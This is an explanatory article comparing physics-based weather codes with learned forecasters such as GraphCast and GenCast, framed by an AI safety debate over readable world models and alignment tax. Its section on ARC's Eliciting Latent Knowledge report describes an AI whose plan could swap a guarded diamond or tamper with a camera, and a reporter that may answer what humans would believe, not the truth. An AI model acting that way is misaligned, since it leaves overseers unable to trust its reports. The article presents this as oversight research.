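# Physics-based codes and learned models in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction: what readable models cost in accuracy

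## Why compare physics-based codes with learned models?

Researchers first worked on weather forecasting and protein structure prediction with programs written from physical theory, and now use neural networks for many purposes in both fields. A weather forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere and computes a later one. Protein structure prediction starts from a protein's sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up its chain, and computes the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. The older programs had been developed for decades when the networks were introduced, but the networks (GraphCast and GenCast in weather, AlphaFold for proteins) have since beaten them on most standard tests.

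That outcome also bears on a dispute within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers want AI systems to represent the world in a form that people can read. Others doubt that such systems could perform as well as systems without that requirement.

### Two ways to build a predictor

A physics-based code, or simulation code, is a program that people write from physical theory to compute how a system behaves. A weather code divides the atmosphere into cells, stores the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each, and uses equations for motion and heat to compute their values a few minutes later. It repeats this step until it reaches the forecast day. A protein code stores the positions of atoms, computes the forces between them from a formula for their energy, and moves every atom a tiny distance at a time. A reader can look for the lines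 that represent gravity in the weather code, or the pull between two electric charges in the protein code.

A learned model is a neural network whose numerical settings come from data. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, its parameters, at every stage. Before training these numbers are more or less random, and so is the output. Training is a loop. The developers feed in an example whose right answer they already have, say the state of the atmosphere at noon on some day in 1995, with the state six hours later as the answer. A single number, the loss *L*, measures how far the network's output lies from that answer. Calculus then gives, for each parameter θ, the slope ∂*L*/∂θ, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The training program moves every parameter a small step the other way:

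θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂θ

Here η sets the step size, and the procedure is called gradient descent. After many rounds the loss is small, and the developers test the network on examples kept out of training. They never have to write down a law of physics in this process, and the finished parameters have no labels for what they represent.

The source of the training data matters for the comparison. An emulator is a learned model trained on the output of a simulation code to reproduce the code's results with much less computation. The learned weather models are partly emulators, because most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by combining observations with a physics-based forecast. AlphaFold is not an emulator, because its main training examples are experimentally determined structures.

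The usual score for a forecast is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives the typical size of the errors, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster predicts 15, 18 and 22 degrees for three towns, and the actual temperatures are 16, 17 and 27. The errors are 1, 1 and 5 degrees. Their squares are 1, 1 and 25, which have a mean of 9, so the RMSE is the square root of 9, or 3 degrees. This is higher than the plain average of the errors, about 2.3 degrees, because squaring gives the largest error extra weight.

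Strictly, an RMSE measures a model's error only on the test cases. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a heatwave hotter than any in the record. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from driving. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. Once other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. The paper also warns that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in new situations.

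### Why some researchers want a world model that people can read

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen in the world. A readable (or legible) world model has parts that stand for things people understand and can check one by one. Such models are appealing for safety because, if an AI system chooses its actions by predicting their results, people who can read those predictions can check them before the system acts.

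Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable) and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. Without a world model, they point out, a verifier can check only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, and most of what people care about is what happens afterwards. But the guarantee can be no better than the world model. In a simple case they give, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system is proved safe over *n* steps within the model. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. An inaccurate readable model therefore weakens the safety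 guarantee, as well as being harder to sell.

The paper sorts ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0 has no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and in the design of the system.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which predicts without showing how.
- Level 2 is a learned model that generates causal models with probabilities attached. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
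- Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models, possibly drafted with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the subject have audited in full.
- Level 4 consists of models of real phenomena for which there is a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physical law.
- Level 5 again has no world model. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world.

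A learned weather model fits Level 1 easily. Simulation codes are harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues count epidemic and particle-physics simulators among hand-written models, which they put at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high, since Level 4 requires a formal proof and Level 5 requires using no model at all. A weather code uses simplified cloud formulas that nobody has rigorously derived from basic physics, so it probably belongs nearer to Level 3.

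They think hand-written models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal with human users, the economy or fragile ecosystems. One of their suggestions is that language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which people could then read. The main difficulty they foresee with this is predictive accuracy. For human behaviour, they concede that there may be "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy". To get around this, they would let the model list a set of things a person might do and require the safety proof to cover each of them. This keeps the model readable but makes its predictions vaguer.

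ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also funded this idea. Its programme's founding document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), holds that teams of humans must audit the mathematical models behind any safety proof, so the modelling language must be one that humans understand. Dalrymple also acknowledged the objection that training AI systems under such proofs "wouldn't be economically competitive", and planned to answer it by building a controller that had verified safety bounds and still outperformed uncertified rivals. The programme has since changed course, which ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes to the speed of progress at the AI frontier. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), reports that £18 million once meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models now goes to tools for formal modelling. The planned contest with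 uncertified systems seems to have been dropped as well, although the programme still aims for scientific modelling without unexplainable "black boxes".

Other proposals differ over how much has to be readable. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the world model must be symbolic AI or conventional software, with no neural networks, because otherwise nobody can have a workable theory of how it will perform. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write small world models as Python programs or structured data files, which people can inspect directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates causal theories that humans can interpret, and the other, a neural network called the inference machine, uses them to answer questions.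 The paper accepts that the network's answer to a particular question will often be more precise than the readable explanation and will generally stay uninterpretable.

### "Gradient descent is more efficient than science"

The best-known argument that making models readable will sacrifice too much accuracy comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, computes what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence whose predicted pictures look best to people. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look just as good as one that stops a thief. The predictor's internal calculations must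 somehow reflect the swap, or its predictions would be wrong. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to reveal that information when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter on cases they understand, but it may learn to give the answer a person would give after watching the video. That answer is right in every training case but wrong when the tampering is beyond human understanding. The report therefore considers using AI assistants to expand what people understand. The assistants would help people do science much faster by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results, until people could label the hard cases correctly too.

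Christiano and colleagues reply to that idea in a passage headed "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent found the predictor's way of modelling the world because it fitted the data well, whereas science changes human understanding only in steps that people can follow. They see no reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge for the same effort, and either might take less effort for a given kind of knowledge. An assistant able to teach people everything in the predictor could therefore plausibly take far more computation to train than the predictor did.

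They support this with an intuition about proteins. They find it very plausible that training a model to explain, step by step, why a given protein has its shape would cost significantly more than training a stronger successor to AlphaFold. They also imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and nothing guarantees that people understand anything about those networks except that their predictions are good.

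The extra computation defeats the proposal because the report's standard is a "competitive" solution, one that needs only a little more computation than training the same AI without the safety requirement. If understanding takes much more than that, developers who skip it will have the better system.

The report claims less here than it may seem to. It uses a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it fails, and that case only has to be plausible. One footnote allows that a builder might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Another mentions the hope that only narrow, well-scoped models will need gradient descent, but sets it aside because the report deals with the worst case. The report also leaves open the possibility that people could study a trained network and understand what it learned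 much sooner than they could have discovered it unaided. In a comment under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Cotra wrote that the method of a theft may be too complicated to explain within the computing budget, but that people can still understand its outcome, an empty room.

The AlphaFold comparison is between something that predicts and something that explains. Comparing AlphaFold with a physics-based simulation is slightly different, because people wrote the simulation from theory they already had. But it tests a claim close to ARC's, that knowledge people can follow will predict less well, for the same effort, than whatever gradient descent finds.

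A readable theory can also fall short in practice because it takes too much computation to use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that the equations of quantum physics cover molecules in principle, but solving them becomes impractical as the molecules grow. Chemists therefore use rougher theories that need less computation but hold over a narrower range.

### Measuring the cost

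The competitiveness cost of a safety requirement, which many AI safety writers call an alignment tax, is the performance a system loses, or the extra computation it needs, because it has to meet that requirement. The LessWrong page on *alignment tax* describes a range from a safe system that loses nothing, so that there is no reason to deploy an unsafe one, to a safe system that loses everything.

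The blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. If the safer model needs *T*% more computation at run time to match the other model's score, the tax is *T*%. For example, the tax is 100% if the model has to run twice on every task and keep the better answer. This conversion works for a simulation code only if more computation improves the forecast. Otherwise, only the gap in scores can be reported. The count should also include training, where ARC's standard applies, because a learned model uses much of its computation before its first forecast, while a simulation code uses most of its computation on each run.

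The acceptable size of the tax depends on how the system is used. The same post suggests that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market for language models, while a tax of ten or a hundred times might be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research. Dalrymple's ARIA thesis sets a far looser standard than ARC's. It requires only that safeguarded systems yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way, as part of a deal in which the main developers agree to hold back together.

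A fair comparison gives both systems the same task, the same inputs and the same scoring. In weather forecasting, the same task means predicting the same quantity at the same places and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The inputs must match because a forecast that starts from fresher observations has an advantage unrelated to the method. Both systems must be scored on the same measure against the same record of what happened, since a network trained to minimise RMSE will tend to look better on RMSE than on other measures.

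Weather is one of the two best-measured cases because forecasting centres issue forecasts every day and can check each one against observations soon afterwards. Proteins are the other because entrants in CASP, a blind contest held every two years, predict structures that are not yet public.

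## How does a physics-based weather code work, and how much of it can a person read?

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best-known physics-based weather codes, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Researchers usually test learned weather models against its forecasts. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, date the idea behind such codes to the start of the twentieth century, before there were computers. Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed observing the present weather and calculating the future weather from the laws of physics. Modern numerical weather prediction still follows this plan.

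### Estimating the present state of the atmosphere

A forecast needs a starting value for every quantity in every cell of the grid. In 2015 global forecasting systems took in about ten million observations a day from satellites, weather balloons, ground stations and other sources, but most cells still had no measurement. Forecasters fill the gaps with a short forecast that starts from the previous estimate. Data assimilation blends that short forecast with the new observations to produce the analysis, a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one time.

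A single temperature is enough to show how the blending works. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12, with a typical error of half a degree. The analysis is the temperature *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*J*(*x*) = (*x* − 10)² / 1² + (*x* − 12)² / 0.5²

Each term grows as *x* moves away from one of the two values. Dividing by the square of the typical error gives the more reliable value more weight. The minimum is at 11.6 degrees, four-fifths of the way from the forecast to the thermometer reading.

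In the real calculation, *x* stands for the entire atmosphere, and the observations come from different times. ECMWF's method, in use since 1997, runs the code through a 12-hour window and compares the run with each observation at about the time it was made. It then adjusts the state at the start of the window and repeats the process until the run fits both the observations and the earlier forecast as closely as possible. Because the equations link wind, pressure and temperature, an observation of one can also correct the others. Satellites measure radiation instead of temperature, so the system calculates the radiation that a satellite would receive from the simulated atmosphere and compares that with the real reading.

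Old analyses make a poor climate record because ECMWF upgrades the IFS about once a year, so a jump in the archive may come from the code rather than the weather. A reanalysis avoids this by applying one fixed version of the system to decades of past observations. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis that uses a 2016 version of the IFS and goes back to 1940. It gives the hourly state of the atmosphere on a grid with a spacing of about 31 kilometres, and relies more on the physics-based forecast where observations are sparse. Its successor, ERA6, will use a newer version, Cycle 49r2 (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026).

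### Computing the next few minutes

From the analysis, the IFS computes forward with the equations for the motion of a fluid, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between the pressure, density and temperature of a gas. The equation for the eastward wind *u* looks like this in simplified form:

rate of change of *u* = −(1/ρ) ∂*p*/∂*x* + *f v* + *F*

The first term is the push on air from high towards low pressure, where *p* is pressure, ρ is air density and *x* is now the distance eastward. The second is the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation, which depends on the northward wind *v* and, through *f*, on latitude. *F* is friction. A meteorologist can point to each of these effects on a weather map.

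Nobody can solve the full set of equations exactly, so the code uses cells and time steps. In 2015 ECMWF's most detailed forecast had grid points 16 kilometres apart, or about two million columns of air. Each time step covered ten minutes, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps.

Many weather processes are smaller than a grid cell, so the code uses parameterisations, which are simplified formulas for the average effect of these processes on a whole cell. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes parameterisations for radiation, turbulence, rising storm clouds, cloud and rain, exchanges with the ground, and drag from hills and atmospheric waves. Each process has its own routine, which takes the values in one column of air and computes a tendency, the rate at which the process changes the temperature, wind or moisture there.

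The routines generally run in sequence, each starting from the values updated by the previous one. The processes they represent happen simultaneously in the atmosphere, so programmers have to choose an order, and their choice affects the forecast. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling report in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* that moving vertical mixing to the end of the sequence improved forecasts of wind near the sea surface. ECMWF has run this version since May 2026.

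A single forecast does not show how reliable it is, and small errors in the starting state can grow very large. ECMWF therefore runs an ensemble (ENS) of 50 more forecasts, each with a slightly different starting state and slightly different settings in the parameterisations. If 15 of the 50 produce rain over a town, the forecaster can put the chance of rain at 30%. The ensemble also has a control forecast, which starts from the unaltered analysis. For years ECMWF issued a separate single forecast on a finer grid, HRES, which was the benchmark for many learned models. The control became equivalent to HRES in 2024, and ECMWF (2026) has now removed the duplicate.

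### A rain formula, term by term

Cloud droplets are so light that they hardly fall. Rain begins when they collide and merge into larger drops, which happens on a scale far below any global grid. In 1969 Edwin Kessler, an American meteorologist, proposed a formula for how fast it happens:

rate = *k* × (*q* − *q*₀) if *q* is above *q*₀, and otherwise zero

Here *q* is the cloud water, in grams per kilogram of air, *q*₀ is a threshold, and *k* sets how quickly the water above the threshold turns into rain. Suppose *k* is 0.001 per second, the threshold is 0.5 g/kg and the cloud holds 1.0 g/kg. The initial rate is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005 g/kg per second, which would turn 0.3 g/kg into rain in ten minutes if it stayed constant. The rate falls as the cloud loses water, so if nothing refills the cloud, the exact amount is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or about 0.23 g/kg. A code that used the initial rate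 for the whole ten minutes would therefore produce a third too much rain, even with a perfect formula.

A person can read all of this. The University of Utah course note *Autoconversion* gives the physical reason for the threshold. Droplets with a radius below about 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) seldom collide, so a cloud must first grow some larger ones. A reader can also work out the formula's implications, such as that a thin cloud never rains, and compare them with real clouds.

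The formula's numbers have much weaker support. *An Attempt to Improve Kessler-Type Parameterization of Warm Cloud Microphysical Conversion Processes* (Yin, Wang and Zhai, 2015) describes *k* as empirical and the threshold as one of the most arbitrary features of Kessler's scheme. Kessler set the threshold at 0.5 grams per cubic metre of air, roughly the 0.5 g/kg in the example. Low, flat cloud layers rarely hold that much water, so the formula produces almost no rain from them. Other codes have used thresholds from 0.35 grams per cubic metre to 2 g/kg. At 2 g/kg, the cloud in the example would produce no rain.

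Physical reasoning can narrow the choice a little. The Utah note gives a way to calculate the threshold from the number of droplets, assuming that rain starts once their average radius reaches 10 micrometres. ECMWF uses 50 droplets per cubic centimetre for air over the sea and 300 for the dirtier air over land. If a cubic metre of air weighs one kilogram, these give thresholds of about 0.2 and 1.3 g/kg. The example cloud would then rain over the sea but not over land, because over land the same water is spread among more droplets and each is too small. This explains why the thresholds differ, but someone still had to choose the 10-micrometre radius.

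The IFS now uses a different formula for the start of rain:

rate = 1350 × *q*^2.47 × *N*^(−1.79) × 1.5

In this formula, *q* is in kilograms per kilogram and *N* is the number of droplets per cubic centimetre. The general behaviour is easy to follow because more water speeds up the rain and more droplets slow it down. For the example cloud, the initial rate would make about 0.04 g/kg of rain in ten minutes over the sea and 0.002 over land, far below Kessler's 0.3. These figures leave out the cloud water that falling drops then sweep up in both schemes. The exponent 2.47 comes from detailed simulations of one kind of cloud, drizzling stratocumulus, not from a physical law. ECMWF applies the formula to other clouds too, arguing that, given so much uncertainty, it is "at least as valid" there as the older formula. The factor of 1.5 allows for uneven cloud water within a grid cell.

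Elsewhere the developers openly tune constants, adjusting them until the forecasts improve. In an earlier, finer-grained cloud model, cloud ice started to turn into snow at a threshold of 0.001 kilograms of ice per kilogram of air. ECMWF set the threshold to a fiftieth of that. Larger grid cells justify a lower value, since part of a cell can hold thick cloud while the average stays low, but the figure itself came from tuning. Tuning is a way of fitting to data, much like training a neural network, except that each constant has a name and a place in a formula that people can question.

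### Tracing a failed forecast

Separate routines let a forecaster follow the contribution of a single process. Suppose a forecast is three degrees too cold over a snowfield at dawn. The forecaster can add up how much each routine warmed or cooled the air during the night, and might find that radiation removed far more heat than instruments at the site recorded. Looking early in the forecast helps because, according to Bauer and colleagues, most systematic errors are already visible in the analysis and the first hours, though still small.

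Sometimes a forecast error can be traced to one rule in the code. According to ECMWF's user guide, versions of the IFS before Cycle 50r1 dropped the rain from simulated showers straight to the ground in the grid cell where it formed. The wind could not carry it, so showers that formed over the sea did not move inland as real ones do. Cycle 50r1 changed the rule, and much of this rain now passes to the routine for larger clouds, where it can drift and evaporate. Polichtchouk and colleagues checked the new version against radar and found better rain forecasts over Europe and the United States. They also call the fault long-standing, so the rule took a long time to replace even though people could read it.

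Forecasters can also rerun the system with one kind of observation removed. If the forecast barely changes, those observations were not responsible for the error. Polichtchouk and colleagues report a related test, in which adding satellite measurements of the sea surface brought the simulated ocean closer to readings from drifting floats.

Correcting one region and rerunning the forecast can show where an error started. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that went badly wrong over Europe. A large wave in the high-altitude westerly winds was out of position, and the displacement had grown day by day. They traced the wave back to the tropical East Pacific, where few instruments measure the wind and the forecast of upper winds was already very poor after 24 hours. When they reran the forecast while holding that region close to the analysis, the error over Europe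 fell by about half.

This is strong evidence about where much of the error came from, but it does not identify a faulty line of code, and the other half of the error must have had some other source. The experiment also needs an analysis from after the event, so it can help explain a failure but could not have been used to predict it. Researchers could in principle run the same test on any model that computes the weather step by step on a map, even one without readable formulas.

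### Where reading stops

Weather codes are very large (Bauer and colleagues mention "millions of lines" of inherited code), and old parts can remain long after they are replaced. The radiation scheme that ECMWF used for its main forecasts from 1989 to 2000 is still the basis of a simplified version used in data assimilation. A team of experts could divide up the routines and check them one at a time, which is roughly how Dalrymple and colleagues want people to audit a world model. The team would still have to find out how the routines behave together. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics*, another page of the user guide, warns that even small changes to cloud processes can have significant effects on cloud and rain, and through them on radiation.

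The combined behaviour of a code can hide errors that cancel each other, for example if it makes too much cloud but each cloud reflects too little sunlight. Correcting only one of those errors makes the forecast worse. In Cycle 50r1, new figures for aerosols, the fine particles in the air, helped to improve temperature forecasts higher up in the tropics. They also shifted a pressure measure in the stratosphere, and errors there rose by up to 15%. Temperature forecasts near the ground in the tropics became slightly worse too. It isn't clear from these scores whether the old version had errors that cancelled or the new figures introduced a new one.

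Wind in the ensemble is a clearer case. In the previous version, the 50 forecasts differed too much in their winds near the surface and produced false extremes. The developers reduced the spread by 15%, and a standard score for ensembles worsened by up to 3%. When Polichtchouk and colleagues accounted for the difference between a reading at one point and the average over a grid cell, the two versions scored almost the same. The excess spread had compensated for an uncertainty that the original scoring left out.

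The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person when that person does not know all the steps that matter to its result. The 2015 forecast easily meets this definition. Two million columns over 1,440 steps make nearly three billion column calculations, and a person who checked one every second would need about 90 years. So the code's developers can know every rule in it and still be unable to trace how those rules produced Tuesday's storm, except by running experiments on the code.

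Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg take this further for climate models, which are structured much like weather codes. Developers build these models over decades and adjust the parts to work together, often with improvised fixes. Lenhard and Winsberg argue that when such a model disagrees with observations, the developers cannot determine which part is at fault. Weather forecasters are better placed because they can check a forecast within days and restart from a new analysis before the errors have mixed. People could name the cause of the shower problem, but Bauer and colleagues concede that finding the sources of systematic errors is still one of the main challenges for weather codes, and a bigger one for climate models.

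### One more day every decade

Despite these difficulties, forecasts have improved steadily for more than thirty years. Bauer and colleagues estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They measure accuracy by how well the forecast and the later analysis agree on where pressure patterns depart from normal at a height of around five kilometres.

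Better physics explains only part of the improvement in forecasts. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few ground stations, caught up with those for the northern hemisphere after 1999, when data assimilation began to make much better use of satellite data. Computing power for forecasting also rose about tenfold every five years. Nobody can say how much of each extra day of forecast range came from faster computers alone, because better physics, better observations and finer grids depend on one another.

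In 2015 the researchers hoped for global grids with a spacing of about one kilometre, which would let models compute many storms directly and do without some of the parameterisations. They expected a future system to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and about ten times as much electricity. Even at that spacing, they wrote, the grid might be too coarse to capture some of the rising air inside storm clouds.

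## How do GraphCast and GenCast work, and by how much did they win on past weather?

Until late 2022, neural networks could forecast the world's weather in seconds, but less accurately than physics-based codes. One standard test is to forecast the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. That height is around 5.5 kilometres, and its highs and lows show the large pressure patterns that shape the weather below. In tests on 2018 weather, ECMWF's five-day forecast of this height had an RMSE of about 34 metres, compared with about 49 metres for FourCastNet, one of the best networks of the time.

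In November 2022 Bi, Xie and colleagues at Huawei Cloud claimed in *Pangu-Weather* (2022) to be the first to beat a leading physics-based system on every quantity they tested. Their model's five-day error was about 30 metres. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A 56-hour forecast takes five runs: two of the 24-hour network, one of the 6-hour network and two of the 1-hour network. Keeping the number of runs low helps because errors build up each time a network works from its own earlier output. The journal version, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), reports an RMSE typically 10% below that of ECMWF's forecast at lead times up to a week.

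### One step of GraphCast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), from Google DeepMind, came out as a preprint a month after Pangu-Weather and appeared in *Science* in 2023. The model is a single network that always predicts the weather six hours ahead. Its input is the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, so it receives the recent change as well as the current values. Each state covers about a million grid points, 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point: five for the surface, and six more (such as temperature, wind and humidity) at each of 37 heights.

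The first part of the network, the encoder, transfers this information from the grid to a mesh that covers the globe. The developers built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split every triangle into four, six times over, and moved the new corners out onto the sphere. This gives 40,962 evenly spread nodes, roughly 110 kilometres apart, whereas the points of a latitude-longitude grid get closer together near the poles.

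The middle part, the processor, does the forecasting by message passing. Each node holds a list of numbers that summarises the weather around it. In each round, the network computes a message along every edge of the mesh from the numbers at its two ends. Each node then adds up its incoming messages and uses the total to update its numbers. GraphCast does 16 rounds, each with its own parameters. If the mesh had only its shortest edges, 16 rounds could carry information less than 2,000 kilometres. The mesh therefore also includes the edges from every earlier stage of the splitting, the longest of which span about 7,000 kilometres.

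The last part, the decoder, maps back to the grid and outputs the change in each value. If the latest state has 12 degrees over Madrid and the decoder gives −3, the forecast for six hours later is 9 degrees. The program then repeats the process, using the new state and the one before it as input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, compared with 1,440 for ECMWF's code in 2015.

GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, which DeepMind fitted to the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017 by gradient descent. The loss was a squared error:

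*L* = average of *w* × (forecast − ERA5)²

The average covers the grid points, variables and forecast steps, and the weight *w* depends on height and grid cell area. The loss covered one step at the start of training and 12 steps, or three days, by the end. This increase improved the longer forecasts.

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one TPU, a Google chip for neural networks. Lam and colleagues put the running time of HRES, ECMWF's single forecast, at about an hour, while Lam (2023), in DeepMind's announcement *GraphCast*, mentions hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. HRES computes more, though, because its grid has about six times as many points on the map and 137 levels instead of GraphCast's 37. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, as much chip time as some 1.3 million ten-day forecasts.

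### The test against HRES

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, which they had kept out of training. They scored 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had a lower RMSE on 90.3% of the targets, and its advantage was statistically significant on 89.9%.

HRES beat GraphCast mostly in the stratosphere, where the training loss gave errors the least weight. Without the highest level in the test, at about 20 kilometres, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the remaining targets, and without the two highest, on 99.7%. It's reasonable to care more about the lower levels, because people live there, but the 90% figure covers the full test as the team designed it.

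GraphCast's margin over HRES varied by task. Its RMSE for the 500-hectopascal height was 7% to 14% lower, depending on the lead time, but the gap was near zero for temperature close to the ground 12 hours ahead. GraphCast also did better on some tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It tracked tropical cyclones more accurately than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. For atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moist air that bring much of California's rain, its error in moisture transport was 25% lower than that of HRES at short lead times and 10% lower at long ones. For extreme heat, HRES was better 12 hours ahead and GraphCast was better at five and ten days.

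The grid for the test was GraphCast's own, at 0.25 degrees, so any finer detail in HRES earned it nothing.

### Which record of the weather to use

Both forecasts have to be scored against a record of the actual weather. ERA5, the obvious choice, would have been unfair to HRES, which starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, produced with a newer version of the code. If ERA5 had 14 degrees over a town at noon and the operational analysis had 14.5, HRES would be half a degree wrong at the start of its forecast.

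Lam and colleagues therefore scored GraphCast against ERA5, and HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts, so that both systems had zero error at the start. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, which tests another learned system, does the same to avoid penalising ECMWF's forecasts for having different biases from ERA5. The Pangu-Weather test appears to have used ERA5 for both sides, which would have favoured the network, most of all at short lead times.

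A fair comparison also requires both models to start from equally recent observations. An analysis for noon includes some observations made after noon. ERA5 analyses include observations from up to nine hours ahead at midnight and noon, but only three hours ahead at 6 am and 6 pm (all in universal time). For HRES, the limit is three hours at every start time. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast only at 6 am and 6 pm, because midnight and noon starts would have given it six more hours of observations than HRES. HRES forecasts from 6 am and 6 pm stop after 3.75 days, so the comparison at longer lead times uses HRES runs from midnight and noon.

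### Turning a smaller error into extra days

Forecasters often think of accuracy in terms of lead time, and a percentage can be converted into it if the rate at which errors grow is known. If the error grows by a fraction *g* each day, and a new model's error is lower by a fraction *r*, then the gain is

days gained = ln(1/(1 − *r*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

If errors grow 15% a day, a model with 10% less error gains about three-quarters of a day (ln(1/0.9)/ln(1.15) = 0.105/0.140), so its forecast for Friday evening is about as good as the old model's forecast for early Friday. GraphCast's 7% to 14% reduction in error would gain it between half a day and a little over one day.

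The result depends heavily on how fast errors grow, and they grow faster in the first days of a forecast than later. Bi and colleagues measured the gain directly, by finding the lead times at which two systems had the same accuracy. Pangu-Weather typically gained 10 to 15 hours over ECMWF's forecast, with an RMSE about 10% lower. That implies errors growing by roughly 20% to 30% a day, so the 15% rule may slightly overstate the networks' gain in lead time within the first week. For humidity, the measured gain was more than a day.

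Physics-based forecasts have historically gained one day of range per decade, including gains from faster computers. At that pace, a gain of 10 to 15 hours takes four to six years.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Some of the networks' advantage on RMSE comes from the measure itself, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit an island with winds of 30 metres per second or pass to the south and leave it with 10. A forecast of 30 has an error of either 0 or 20, so its RMSE over many such cases is about 14. A forecast of 20 has an RMSE of only 10, because it is wrong by 10 every time, even though the island will never get a wind of 20.

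Training on squared error pushes a network towards this average at every grid point. The further ahead it forecasts, the more possible outcomes there are, so the storms and fronts it predicts blur into smooth patches. HRES computes one possible course of the weather from its equations, and its storms stay sharp. If one is in the wrong place, HRES is penalized twice, once for the storm it predicted and once for the one it missed.

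Averages can also give wrong results when someone calculates other quantities from them. If the wind will blow at 10 metres per second from either the east or the west, the average of the two is no wind at all. In an early version of *GenCast*, the paper on DeepMind's next model, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found that wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's forecasts were much too low on average, probably for this reason.

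Lam and colleagues tested how much of GraphCast's lead came from blurring. They smoothed each system's forecasts with a filter fitted to minimize RMSE, then compared the two again. GraphCast was still better on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, so blurring explains few of its wins. But smoothing a single map is a cruder way of averaging than taking the mean of many forecasts, so a comparison with ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, is a stronger test.

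### How GenCast makes many sharp forecasts

DeepMind's GenCast produces an ensemble instead of an average. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 (*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, 2024). They added random noise to the change in the atmosphere over 12 hours and trained the network to recover the original change from the noisy version and the two preceding atmospheric states.

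To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 rounds. Suppose the storm can again go two ways. At first the noise contains no information about the storm's path, so the network's best estimate is the same blur that GraphCast would give. The program moves only part of the way towards that estimate, and the remaining noise happens to fit one path slightly better than the other. Each later estimate leans further towards that path, until the last round leaves a single sharp storm on the map. Different starting noise could have produced a storm on the other path.

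This works even though the network is still trained on squared error and so still outputs an average. In the last rounds, it averages only over outcomes that fit the almost finished change, and those are nearly identical. The program adds the finished change to the current state and starts the next 12-hour step from fresh noise. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and 50 such forecasts with different noise make an ensemble comparable with ENS.

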